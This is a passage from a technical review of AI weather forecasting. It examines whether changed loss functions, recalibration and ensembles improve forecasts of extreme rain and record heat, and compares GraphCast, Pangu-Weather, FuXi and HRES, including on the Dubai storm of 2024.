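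Their other main finding is that the AI models' performance depends on the starting data, the estimate of the current weather from which each forecast begins. Given the same starting data, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather generally beat the physical models. The AI models beat ECMWF's own model when they started from ECMWF's data, but not when they started from the Korean model's data. Shin and colleagues think that ECMWF's data are better and also suit networks trained on ECMWF products. The same network can therefore perform differently at two weather centres, and some of its errors in Korean rain may come from starting data unlike the data it was trained on.

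## Does a changed loss add skill or trade misses for false alarms?

A network trained with a loss that favours heavy rain catches more downpours and gives more false alarms. A forecaster can get a similar result from the old network by issuing warnings at a lower forecast value. The new loss adds skill only if the retrained network ranks cases better, so that more of its highest forecasts fall where the heavy rain does.

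### Different numbers, same information

In the eight-cell example, minimizing squared error gives a forecast of 5 mm/h in every cell. Weighting the storm by 7 in the loss raises the forecast to 20 mm/h in every cell. At a warning level of 20 mm/h, the first forecast gives no warnings and the second gives eight, of which one is a hit and seven are false alarms. But lowering the warning level to 5 mm/h for the first forecast gives the same eight warnings.

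The two losses also rank cells in the same order when the chance of a storm varies from cell to cell. If a cell has a probability *p* of getting 40 mm/h and otherwise stays dry, the ordinary mean is 40*p* and the weighted mean is 280*p*/(1 + 6*p*), and both rise with *p*. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) relates this kind of weighting to a 2001 theorem by Charles Elkan. For yes-or-no forecasts, giving events a weight *w* and warning at 50% has the same effect as using no weights and warning at 1/(1 + *w*), or 12.5% when *w* is 7.

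*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a simulation with 10,000 skewed outcomes that depend on a single weather variable. It compares three forecasts, the exact conditional mean, median and 0.9 quantile, which by construction rise and fall together. The mean has the lowest root-mean-square error (7.58, against 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the quantile), and the median has the lowest absolute error. EasyUQ recalibrates forecasts using only their order, so after recalibration all three have the same CRPS, 3.52.

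In real rain, two places can have the same average but different chances of a cloudburst. Suppose one cell will certainly get steady rain of 8 mm/h, while another has a one-in-eight chance of 40 mm/h and otherwise stays dry. Their means are 8 and 5 mm/h, so a warning level low enough to include the second cell also produces a false alarm for the first. Their 0.9 quantiles are 8 and 40 mm/h, so a warning level of 20 mm/h includes only the second. Giving rain above 20 mm/h a weight of 7 in the loss also ranks the second cell higher, with forecasts of 8 and 20 mm/h.

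Even a perfect network can therefore give better warnings if it is trained with a different loss. The size of the improvement depends on how often steady rain and possible cloudbursts have similar averages, and only tests on real rain can show how often that happens.

### One network, three losses

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's Dutch radar experiment comes close to such a test. They trained the same small U-Net with squared error, absolute error, and the pinball loss for three quantiles at once. Only the loss and the number of output maps differed. The table gives the results for rain of at least 20 mm/h, averaged over the next hour. The last column covers all rain rates. Precision and the approximate frequency bias are calculated from the reported recall and false alarm ratio.

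| Output | Recall | Precision | Frequency bias | CSI | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.4 | 0.039 | 0.0151 |
| Network trained on absolute error | 0.044 | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.0161 |
| Quantile network, median | 0.076 | 0.203 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.0138 |
| Quantile network, 0.9 quantile | 0.282 | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.107 | – |
| Quantile network, 0.95 quantile | 0.376 | 0.110 | 3.4 | 0.096 | – |

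Moving from the 0.9 to the 0.95 quantile looks like a plain trade. Recall rises, precision falls and CSI drops slightly.

By contrast, the step from squared error to the 0.9 quantile seems to have improved the ranking of cells. The quantile map gives about five times as many warnings as the squared-error network, yet a slightly larger share of them are right. Lowering the squared-error network's warning level would add cells where it forecast less rain, and those warnings should come true less often, so it probably couldn't match the quantile map. Scoring the squared-error network at several lower warning levels would test this.

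The median output shows the same thing without extra warnings. It forecasts 20 mm/h about as rarely as the squared-error network, but its CSI is about 50% higher. At 10 mm/h, its recall (0.144 against 0.073) and precision (0.354 against 0.244) are both higher.

The most surprising result is in the last column, where the median output has an 8.6% lower squared error than the network trained to minimise squared error. No output could have a lower squared error than the exact conditional mean, so the squared-error network must have been well short of predicting it. The change of loss therefore affected how well the network learned as well as what it was meant to predict.

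The network trained on absolute error has the same target as the quantile network's median output and nearly the same absolute error (0.0348 against 0.0345), but a much higher squared error. The main difference in training was that the quantile network also predicted the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that these extra tasks helped the shared layers learn features of heavy rain that also improved the median.

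Tuning may explain part of the gain. The weight of the two upper quantiles was the one, of several tried, that gave the median output the lowest squared error on validation data. The other two networks had no comparable setting.

The sample is also narrow. From about 420,000 radar maps, the researchers kept only cases in which rain covered at least half of the final map, which left 5,734 for training and 1,557 for testing. The test therefore excludes most isolated thunderstorms and can't measure false alarms on dry days. They trained each version five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

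### Is the loss a bigger obstacle than the data?

Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* that the main obstacle to predicting extreme rain is "the loss, not the data". They say that adding synthetic storms to the training set helps little until the loss changes.

The networks estimate daily rain on a 4 km grid from ERA5 data on a 25 km grid. The baseline is trained with a weighted absolute error, whose weights increase with observed rain up to 23.4 mm a day and are constant above that. The new version, Q-SRDRN, keeps the main layers but has four outputs, for the 0.5, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles, and is trained with the pinball loss.

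The Florida test data contain 2,111 cases of at least 200 mm in a day, counting each grid cell on each day separately. The baseline detected 88 of them and the 0.999 quantile detected 1,598. In part of Texas, the number detected rose from 2 to 8,776 out of 10,720.

The 0.999 quantile should give many false alarms, since a correct one reaches 200 mm wherever the chance of that much rain is at least one in a thousand. Najafi and colleagues report hits and the rare-event score SEDI, which together imply roughly 17,000 false alarms in Florida for the quantile output, against about 140 for the baseline. The quantile output therefore forecast 200 mm about nine times as often as it occurred, and about one warning in twelve was right. Its CSI would be about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the baseline. Part of the eighteenfold rise in hits therefore comes from accepting more false alarms, but we can't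 tell how much without results for the baseline at a lower warning level.

To test their claim about data, Najafi and colleagues used a generative network to create 83 synthetic days of extreme rain, less than 1% of the training set, and trained both networks with and without them. The table gives the results at 200 mm a day in Florida.

| Output | Hits without synthetic days | Hits with synthetic days | SEDI without | SEDI with |
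|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weighted absolute error | 88 | 95 | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Q-SRDRN, median | 14 | 1,038 | 0.405 | 0.866 |
| Q-SRDRN, 0.999 quantile | 1,598 | 1,558 | 0.932 | 0.922 |

The baseline hardly benefited. Najafi and colleagues attribute this to training on absolute error, which leads the model to make one middling prediction for real and synthetic days with similar inputs. They say the weights worsen this conflict between the two kinds of day by counting a synthetic downpour 20 times as much as a dry cell. The weights also stop growing at 23.4 mm, so they do nothing to separate an ordinary wet day from a 200 mm flood. The baseline predicted 43% too much rain on average and still missed 96% of the floods.

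The median row is hard to reconcile with the slogan. With the new loss alone, the median output had fewer hits than the baseline. When the synthetic days were added too, it had 1,038 hits and only about 1,200 false alarms, as estimated from its SEDI. That gives a CSI of about 0.3, several times that of the 0.999 quantile. The best warnings in the experiment therefore came from changing both the loss and the data.

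The jump probably occurred because the added examples helped the network learn how the inputs differ on the most extreme days, which it had failed to do before. A change in the median it was supposed to predict can't explain the jump, since Najafi and colleagues calculate that 83 days among 12,400 shift that median by less than 0.6%. In the Dutch experiment, too, the main gain for the median seems to have come from better learning.

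The jump also depends on a single training run without synthetic days, so there is no measure of how much the 14 hits would vary between runs. Najafi and colleagues repeated only the version with synthetic days. Over five runs, its 0.999 quantile found 75.8% of the 200 mm cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

Even with the new loss, adding synthetic days could still make predictions worse. Raising their number from 83 to 186 made Q-SRDRN worse on most scores, and in California synthetic days lowered the median's SEDI at 200 mm from 0.833 to 0.739. At 300 mm in Florida, the 0.999 quantile without synthetic days found only 19 of 75 cases. Najafi and colleagues attribute this limit to the coarse ERA5 inputs.

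### Training for the threshold that matters

Warning services often need to know only whether rain will exceed a set amount. The German Weather Service, for example, has warning levels at 15, 25 and 40 mm in an hour. *Training of AI-based nowcasting models for rainfall early warning* (Ayzel and Heistermann, 2025) tests whether a network predicts threshold crossings better if it learns only that task.

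The general network, RainNet2024, was trained with squared error to predict rain five minutes ahead. To forecast an hour ahead, it repeatedly takes its own output as input. The specialised version, RainNet2024-S, has nearly the same design but predicts directly whether the next hour's total will reach a given threshold, with a separate network for each threshold. Its loss is one minus a smooth version of CSI, calculated from the network's outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of yes-or-no counts.

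They used 19,613 short, heavy rain events in Germany, training on those from 2001 to 2015 and testing on those from 2019 and 2020. In the table, the general network comes first in each pair. The frequency bias is again derived from recall and the share of false warnings.

| Threshold (mm in an hour) | CSI | Recall | Precision | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.340 / 0.402 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
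| 10 | 0.182 / 0.246 | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.6 / 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.094 / 0.160 | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.042 / 0.113 | 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.2 / 1.5 |

The gain in CSI is about 0.06 or 0.07 in every row, but it isn't equally strong evidence of skill in each. At 5 mm, the specialised network is more skilful, because it has fewer misses and fewer false alarms while forecasting events about as often as the general one. At 20 mm, it forecasts events about nine times as often as the general network and its precision falls by nearly half, so much of the improvement could come from a lower cut-off.

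Training on CSI builds that lower cut-off into the network. A CSI of 0.113 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.20. If that is the best achievable F1, the cut-off that maximises it is half that value, which means warning at a chance of only 10%. The cut-off is hard to change later because Ayzel and Heistermann expect outputs trained this way to bunch near 0 and 1, so a user with a different tolerance for false alarms may need a new network.

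Even the gain at 5 mm may not come from the changed loss. The specialised networks also predicted an hourly total in one step, which avoids the blur that can build up over twelve steps. Each network also trained only on data in which rain reached that network's threshold, and the choice of training data can matter by itself. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a generative nowcasting model trained on rain-rich samples forecast more rain at every threshold than one trained on evenly drawn samples. It also had a higher CSI on both rain-rich and ordinary test data, but its calibration was modestly worse.

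A referee also objected that a test made up only of heavy-rain events leaves out the days when a network warns of a cloudburst and none comes. Ayzel and Heistermann reply in their *Response to both referees* that most cells in the test maps are non-events anyway, with only 0.19% reaching 20 mm. This answers only part of the objection. Dry cells beside a cloudburst test whether the network can place a storm, but not whether it can tell that none will form on a humid day. Scoring the whole of 2019 and 2020, as the referee suggested, would have tested both.

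### Recalibrate first, then compare

To tell whether a changed loss ranks pixels better or only raises the forecasts, researchers can adjust the old model's amounts before comparing it with the new one. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, do this by matching ranks. For example, if a model's forecasts exceed 20 mm/h as often as the observations exceed 30 mm/h on held-out storms, they replace a forecast of 20 with 30. They do this across the whole range of values, separately for each model. The adjustment can't change which of two pixels has the higher forecast, so any improvement it brings doesn't require a better ranking.

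They applied it to published nowcasting models on SEVIR, a US dataset of radar storms. One of these models, CasCast, adds a diffusion model to a deterministic network. Its developers reported a large gain in CSI at a threshold that only 0.081% of pixels reach. They computed CSI on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, counting a block as an event if any pixel in it reached the threshold. Munim and colleagues reran both stages of CasCast.

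| Model | Frequency bias before | CSI before | CSI after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 0.17 | 0.147 | 0.264 |
| With diffusion model | 1.04 | 0.307 | 0.298 |

One recalibration shrank the diffusion model's CSI advantage from 109% to 13%. Two others, tailored to this threshold and block size, left the diffusion model slightly behind. The three methods removed 88% to 106% of the gain. The higher CSI is therefore poor evidence that the diffusion model places extreme rain better, though the model is still useful because it produces realistic amounts directly and can generate an ensemble.

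Raw scores can be misleading. Of two networks with the same architecture, trained by different teams, one had a CSI 29.5% lower than the other's before recalibration and 5.3% higher afterwards. Recalibration reversed which system scored higher in 64 of 450 comparisons among six forecasting systems. The changes were generally larger when the two systems' frequency biases differed more.

Recalibration can also reveal skill that flattened peaks had hidden. EarthFormer, a deterministic network with a frequency bias of 0.28, beat a repeat of the last radar image by 8% before the adjustment and by 31% after.

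The same doubt applies to tests of loss weights. Evaluating NOAA's HRRRCast, Carpenter and colleagues report that weighting extreme values up to three times as much improved the fractions skill score over an unweighted loss. A weight of five did about as well for precipitation, but they warn that weights that grow too fast make the forecast distribution less realistic. The fractions skill score at a fixed threshold also rises when a model simply forecasts heavy rain closer to the right frequency. Comparing the weighted model with a recalibrated unweighted one would show how much of the gain remains.

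A decisive experiment would train the same network with several losses on the same data and test each version on an unbroken period that includes dry days. Before the test, researchers would recalibrate every version on separate data, or set its warning level so that all versions issue the same number of warnings. They would also include a network that predicts the probability of exceeding the threshold, because recalibrating a mean can't correct the order of the cells with averages of 8 and 5 mm/h. If the version trained with a new loss still had fewer misses at the same number of warnings, the loss would have added skill.

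Each version would also need several training runs. When Munim and colleagues trained a network for counting people in crowds five times, changing only the random starting point, its CSI ranged from 0.002 to 0.32. The runs that forecast too few events generally had the lowest scores. If rain networks vary even a fraction as much, a single run per loss can't show which loss is better.

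## Are AI models really worse than physical models on extremes?

A forecast that flattens the peaks can still rank dangerous places above safe ones, so forecasts from a model that rarely predicts extremes may contain as much information about them as forecasts from one that often does. This possibility is central to the dispute over AI models and extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) make the main case against the AI models, which they tested worldwide in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

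### Record heat, cold and wind

For each 25 km grid cell on land and each calendar month, Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these limits in a test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring cells were counted separately, so many of these records came from the same weather systems. They left out rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends strongly on the grid.

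The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all deterministic. The physical benchmark was HRES, a single run of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 9 km. Over all land cells in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the severity of those that occurred. This underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

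Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models extrapolate poorly. They argue that the models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns and have something like a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The equations of a physical model have no such limit. One apparent exception they mention is GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024. They expect AI models that predict distributions to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same data.

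### The forecaster's dilemma

In a test that covers only places where a storm struck, a forecaster who predicts a storm everywhere, every day, gets a perfect score. Lerch and colleagues described this problem in 2017 as the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters judged this way have to choose between forecasting honestly and exaggerating to score well.

The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues selects cases in this way. HRES benefits if it varies more than its rivals, even if it doesn't exaggerate. In the earlier bell-curve example, a conditional mean with a correlation of 0.7 has 70% of the observed standard deviation. The table compares it with a physical forecast that varies as much as the weather but has a correlation of only 0.6, giving root-mean-square errors in units of the observed standard deviation.

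| Forecast | Error, all cases | Error when the observation is 3 above average | Average forecast in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean, correlation 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Physical forecast, correlation 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

The physical forecast contains less information and does worse overall, but it does better on the extremes. The conditional mean's shortfall also grows in proportion to the observed departure, although nothing caps its forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the real test, where even an ideal conditional mean can fall further short as the selected outcomes become more extreme. A growing shortfall is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

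However, the example's physical forecast also falls well short, by 1.2 standard deviations in the cases above, whereas HRES had only mild biases even far beyond the old records.

### An average against a single simulation

Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing HRES with the AI models confuses the kind of forecast with its quality. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, whereas the AI models estimate the average of all possible courses.

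This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it explains less well why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the eight-cell example, the guessed storm represents a single simulation and the blur represents an average. The guess puts the storm in the correct cell one time in eight, so its average forecast for that cell is 5 mm/h, the same as the blur's. A single simulation has a smaller average shortfall on observed extremes only if it places them better than a random draw from the possible outcomes would.

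HRES seems to have had some such advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that, on the heat records of 2022, it forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physical ensemble in more than 80% of cases. If HRES were just one more member of the ensemble, the figure should be about 50%. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble that year, which may have helped. It may also have benefited from being checked against data that came from HRES itself.

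Zhang and colleagues did two checks against the forecaster's dilemma. In one, they kept only cases where HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, say that this check fails to avoid the dilemma, but they describe it as also selecting cases by the observations, which the published version does not do. The check still isn't quite neutral, because a record forecast from HRES is information that GraphCast didn't have, and it makes an outcome above GraphCast's forecast more likely.

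The other check is stronger. Zhang and colleagues shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual spread and calculated precision and recall at each step. A flattened forecast can do well on this test, because shifting it up has much the same effect as lowering the warning level. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at the same recall.

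But the models were scored against different sets of records. Zhang and colleagues followed a common practice and evaluated the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which it starts. In 2020 that analysis contained three times as many cold records as ERA5 and six times as many wind records. Precision and recall tend to be higher for more common events, which favours HRES for cold and wind. The two datasets had nearly equal numbers of heat records, so this difference can't explain the result for heat.

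The choice of dataset also matters for heat. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records two days ahead if the errors were measured against ERA5. HRES did best when the errors were measured against the HRES analysis instead. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset the team used, so that part of the original finding is more robust. Zhang and colleagues had also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES did better there too.

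### Scoring the tail without selecting the outcomes

Biegert and colleagues take a different approach. They convert each single forecast into a probability distribution with EasyUQ, which uses only the order of the forecasts, and then score the part of the distribution above a threshold *t*:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the rain is at or below *z*, and *y* is the observed rain. The term 1(*y* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if the observation is at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. Because the threshold is fixed in advance and every case counts, including those without an extreme, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe.

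The table shows the score for the eight-cell storm with a threshold of 20 mm/h. In the middle column, the test covers only the cell that the storm hit.

| Forecast | Storm cell only | All eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h in every cell | 20 | 20 |
| 40 mm/h in one guessed cell | 17.5 expected | 35 expected |
| 40 mm/h in every cell | 0 | 140 |
| A one-in-eight chance of 40 mm/h in each cell | 15.3 | 17.5 |

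Forecasting a storm everywhere scores best if only the storm cell is counted, but does badly if all eight cells are. The last row has the lowest score over all eight cells because its probabilities are correct. With a long enough archive, EasyUQ would bring the other three forecasts to the same score of 17.5, since none of them contains any information about which cell the storm will hit.

Biegert and colleagues applied this to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using forecasts of one to ten days ahead from 702 starting times in 2020. They took their thresholds, including monthly records, from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2019, and used ERA5 as the truth for every model. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they tested.

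Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they included rain. ERA5 had 14,417 monthly records for 24-hour rainfall in 2020, at 27% of the grid points. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain. GraphCast scored better than HRES and FuXi at every lead time. Its advantage over HRES was large one day ahead and small at longer lead times.

This is less favourable to AI than it sounds, because GraphCast learned from ERA5's rainfall and HRES did not. EasyUQ can correct systematic differences in amount, but not ERA5's errors in where and when rain fell, which GraphCast may have learned to reproduce. Biegert and colleagues repeated their tests for the other variables with ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, but that dataset has no 24-hour rainfall. The grid cells were also about 170 km wide at the equator, so a rainfall record meant unusually heavy rain over a large region, and a local cloudburst would hardly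 show.

They also fitted EasyUQ separately at each grid point, using the same year that they scored. The grid points with any rainfall records had fewer than two on average. If a model's highest forecast is for the day with the most rain, the fitted distribution can put all its probability on the amount that fell and get a perfect score. This helps every model, but the scores therefore measure how well the forecasts ranked the days of 2020, not how good a warning anyone could have issued at the time.

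If EasyUQ's archive contains only earlier weather, it gives every new record a probability of zero, so all models get the same score. For less extreme thresholds, Biegert and colleagues could use separate years, fitting EasyUQ to 2018 and 2019 and scoring HRES and Pangu-Weather on 2020. The ranking stayed largely the same for the most extreme 1% of temperatures, winds and pressures, but the test didn't include rain.

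Zhang has since joined Biegert and colleagues in a follow-up on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. They started GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and HRES from the same analysis and used that analysis as the truth. HRES did best when they scored only observed records. With the threshold-weighted score after conversion, HRES still did best at short lead times but was no longer consistently ahead. The AI models' errors came mostly from missed records, while those of HRES came mostly from false alarms. The differences in ranking came mainly from poor calibration rather than a poorer ability to tell record days from other days.

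A phone app that shows one temperature, or a warning system triggered when one forecast passes a fixed level, will miss more records with a flattened model, even if a statistician could recover the missing information. The warning from Zhang and colleagues therefore holds for anyone who acts on a single forecast, whether or not poor extrapolation is the reason.

### Ensembles on record heat

If single forecasts are hard to compare, an alternative is to compare ensembles. Wessel and colleagues did this with forecasts of heat over land during 2022, up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They also corrected the physical ensemble with a standard statistical method, which fits a bell curve at each location using forecasts from earlier years. They used the HRES analysis as the truth.

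The table shows how many of the observed heat records exceeded every ensemble member. The last column gives the improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected physical ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record and 0 otherwise).

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score |
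|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The physical ensemble completely missed far more records than the AI ensembles, but a simple correction removed that gap. Much of the problem was therefore members that were too alike and too cool, rather than a lack of information about the heat. The share of missed records is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because it counts only records that occurred, so it favours ensembles with a wide spread. The corrected ensemble forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they happened. Both AI ensembles still beat it on the Brier score, which penalises such false alarms.

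During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. For Brussels, however, the AI ensembles at first forecast too much heat.

These results also depend on which dataset is taken as the truth. The HRES analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but the two had only 317,268 in common. With ERA5 as the truth, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, while the AI ensembles were better at three and a half days. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. About half of the station records were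 above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. The AI models were still better at the stations, but by much less than in the main comparison.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using a coarser grid and ERA5 as the main truth. Two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physical ensemble, by 18–34% for record heat and 34–41% for record cold. For wind, three were 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

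A better score doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts of the records themselves. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases where no record occurred, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that didn't happen. That is useful to people who receive warnings, but it isn't evidence that the model forecasts actual record heat better. But for cold far beyond the old records, all four AI ensembles did better on the records that occurred.

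Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out trouble with extrapolation. The results do show that any such trouble didn't make the AI ensembles worse than the physical one at forecasting record heat in 2022. But that year may not be typical, and Zhang and colleagues said in May 2026 that they were still evaluating probabilistic AI models themselves.

### The evidence for rain

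Record heat usually covers a wide area and changes smoothly from place to place, while record rain can fall on one valley and miss the next. A model can therefore forecast record heat well and record rain poorly. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast extreme rain beyond the historical record.

Loveday and Hertneky used rain gauges to compare GraphCast with HRRR, a US physical model on a 3 km grid, in 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024. Their threshold-weighted score covered six-hour totals above the local 99th percentile in ERA5. When they compared each gauge with the nearest grid value, GraphCast scored better at every lead time up to 48 hours, even though it forecast heavy rain much too rarely. As the eight-cell table shows, a single forecast that never reaches the threshold can beat a realistic storm in the wrong place (20 against 35).

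To reduce this double penalty, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the grid values in an area around each gauge as equally likely outcomes, using areas of similar size for both models. HRRR did better at short lead times but not at longer ones. They suggest that its early advantage may come from the radar data it takes in. For rain above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at a lead time of six hours, and only with the larger of two areas. GraphCast therefore doesn't look clearly worse than a physical model on heavy rain a day or two ahead. But the comparison didn't use a true ensemble from either model, and its thresholds were well below record rainfall.

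Schmitt and colleagues compared ensembles, using satellite rainfall as the truth. For one-day forecasts of rain above the 95th percentile, ECMWF's physical ensemble and the version of AIFS trained on ERA5 with CRPS had almost the same Brier skill score. Laxmi, which has the same design as AIFS but was trained on satellite data for rain, scored more than 50% higher than either. The training data made a much larger difference than whether the model was AI or physical. However, Laxmi was trained on the same satellite product used as the truth, so some of its lead may reflect that product's errors.

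The physical model did better at the highest amounts. Across ten tropical storms that hit India, Laxmi had the best Brier score in 12 of 20 comparisons at 50 and 100 mm, and the other two ensembles had four each. At 250 mm, Laxmi and the physical ensemble each had the best score five times. In the global test, Laxmi never produced more than 300 mm in a day, while the physical ensemble produced such totals about 10% as often as the satellites recorded them. Ten storms are too few to settle which is better, but a limit on extrapolation would matter most at these highest amounts.

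A decisive test would score AI and physical ensembles on record rainfall measured by gauges or radar, with the records taken from the same instruments. Both would start from equally good data, and the test would include every day, wet or dry. Researchers would score the ensembles as issued and again after a correction fitted to earlier years, which would have to work for rainfall heavier than any in its archive. They would report how often each ensemble forecast a record and how much of its score came from days when a record was set.

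There should be enough records for this test. In an unchanging climate, the chance that a month's wettest day beats those of the previous 40 years is one in 41. Each gauge would set about 0.3 monthly records a year, and 5,000 gauges would set nearly 1,500. A single storm can set many of them at once, so the test would probably still need several years of forecasts.

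## Can a network forecast more rain than it was trained on?

A network's arithmetic allows it to forecast record rain, because its last step is usually a weighted sum, which has no upper limit. Whether its forecasts keep rising as the weather becomes more extreme depends on what it learned from milder cases.

Rain can be heavier than any in the training data for one place, or heavier than any in the training data for the whole world. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a network could forecast a local record. It could extrapolate from weaker storms of the same kind in the same area, or it could apply what it learned from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which the paper calls translocation.

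The heat, cold and wind records in the previous section were each for one grid cell and one month, so a global model could have forecast many of them by translocation alone.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, rain over a square 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues compared forecasts from three AI models with the 60 mm peak in ERA5.

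| Source | Peak rain in 12 hours (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 60 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

Five days ahead, all three models predicted the timing to within 12 hours. GraphCast's total for the whole storm was about 10% too low, and AIFS's was about 15% too low.

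All the models could therefore forecast more rain than the local maximum. FuXi's five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm, but its one-day forecast was well above that, and the same one of FuXi's three networks produced both.

Rain gauges recorded far more than ERA5's area average. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm at Dubai Airport and a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours at another station in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. These totals aren't directly comparable with ERA5's average, because a gauge measures a single spot and the totals cover a longer period. But a forecast that matched ERA5 could still have badly understated the flood risk in parts of the city.

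ERA5 is a reasonable reference for the narrower question of whether a network can exceed its training data. The 33 mm limit is an ERA5 value, so a fair test has to measure the new storm the same way. The result doesn't show that AI models have an advantage. Sun and colleagues note that ECMWF found its physical model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, a low-pressure system that forms where warm and cold air meet. To find out whether the models could have learned from similar storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues searched the ERA5 training data for such cyclones between 20°N and 50°N. They tracked the cyclones by their low surface pressure, removed any within 500 km of a tropical cyclone, and kept those from November to April that brought more than 60 mm in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 km of their centre.

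They found many, the wettest of which brought 126 mm in 12 hours. The search also showed that the flow of moisture from the south was unprecedented for Dubai. The southerly wind about 1.5 km above the ground and the humidity were each within their past range there, but they had never been so high together. Similar storms in other regions had carried as much moisture.

The next test measured which parts of the world affected the forecast for Dubai. Sun and colleagues calculated how much the rain a model predicted six hours ahead, at one point near the city, would change if each input value changed slightly. The map of these sensitivities is called the effective receptive field. GraphCast's forecast depended mainly on nearby weather but also slightly on points across the globe, in a pattern that matched its mesh. AIFS's forecast depended on a long band of latitudes. Even a jet stream blowing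 at 100 metres per second carries air only about 2,150 km in six hours, so much of this influence can't come from air reaching Dubai.

Sun and colleagues take the wide receptive fields as support for translocation, but the receptive field is weak evidence for or against it. They acknowledge that a model can use distant inputs without having learned from distant storms. Even a network with inputs from only a few hundred kilometres around each point could transfer what it learned from one region to another if it applied the same learned functions everywhere. GraphCast does this at every point of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the same numbers that later produce the forecast for Dubai.

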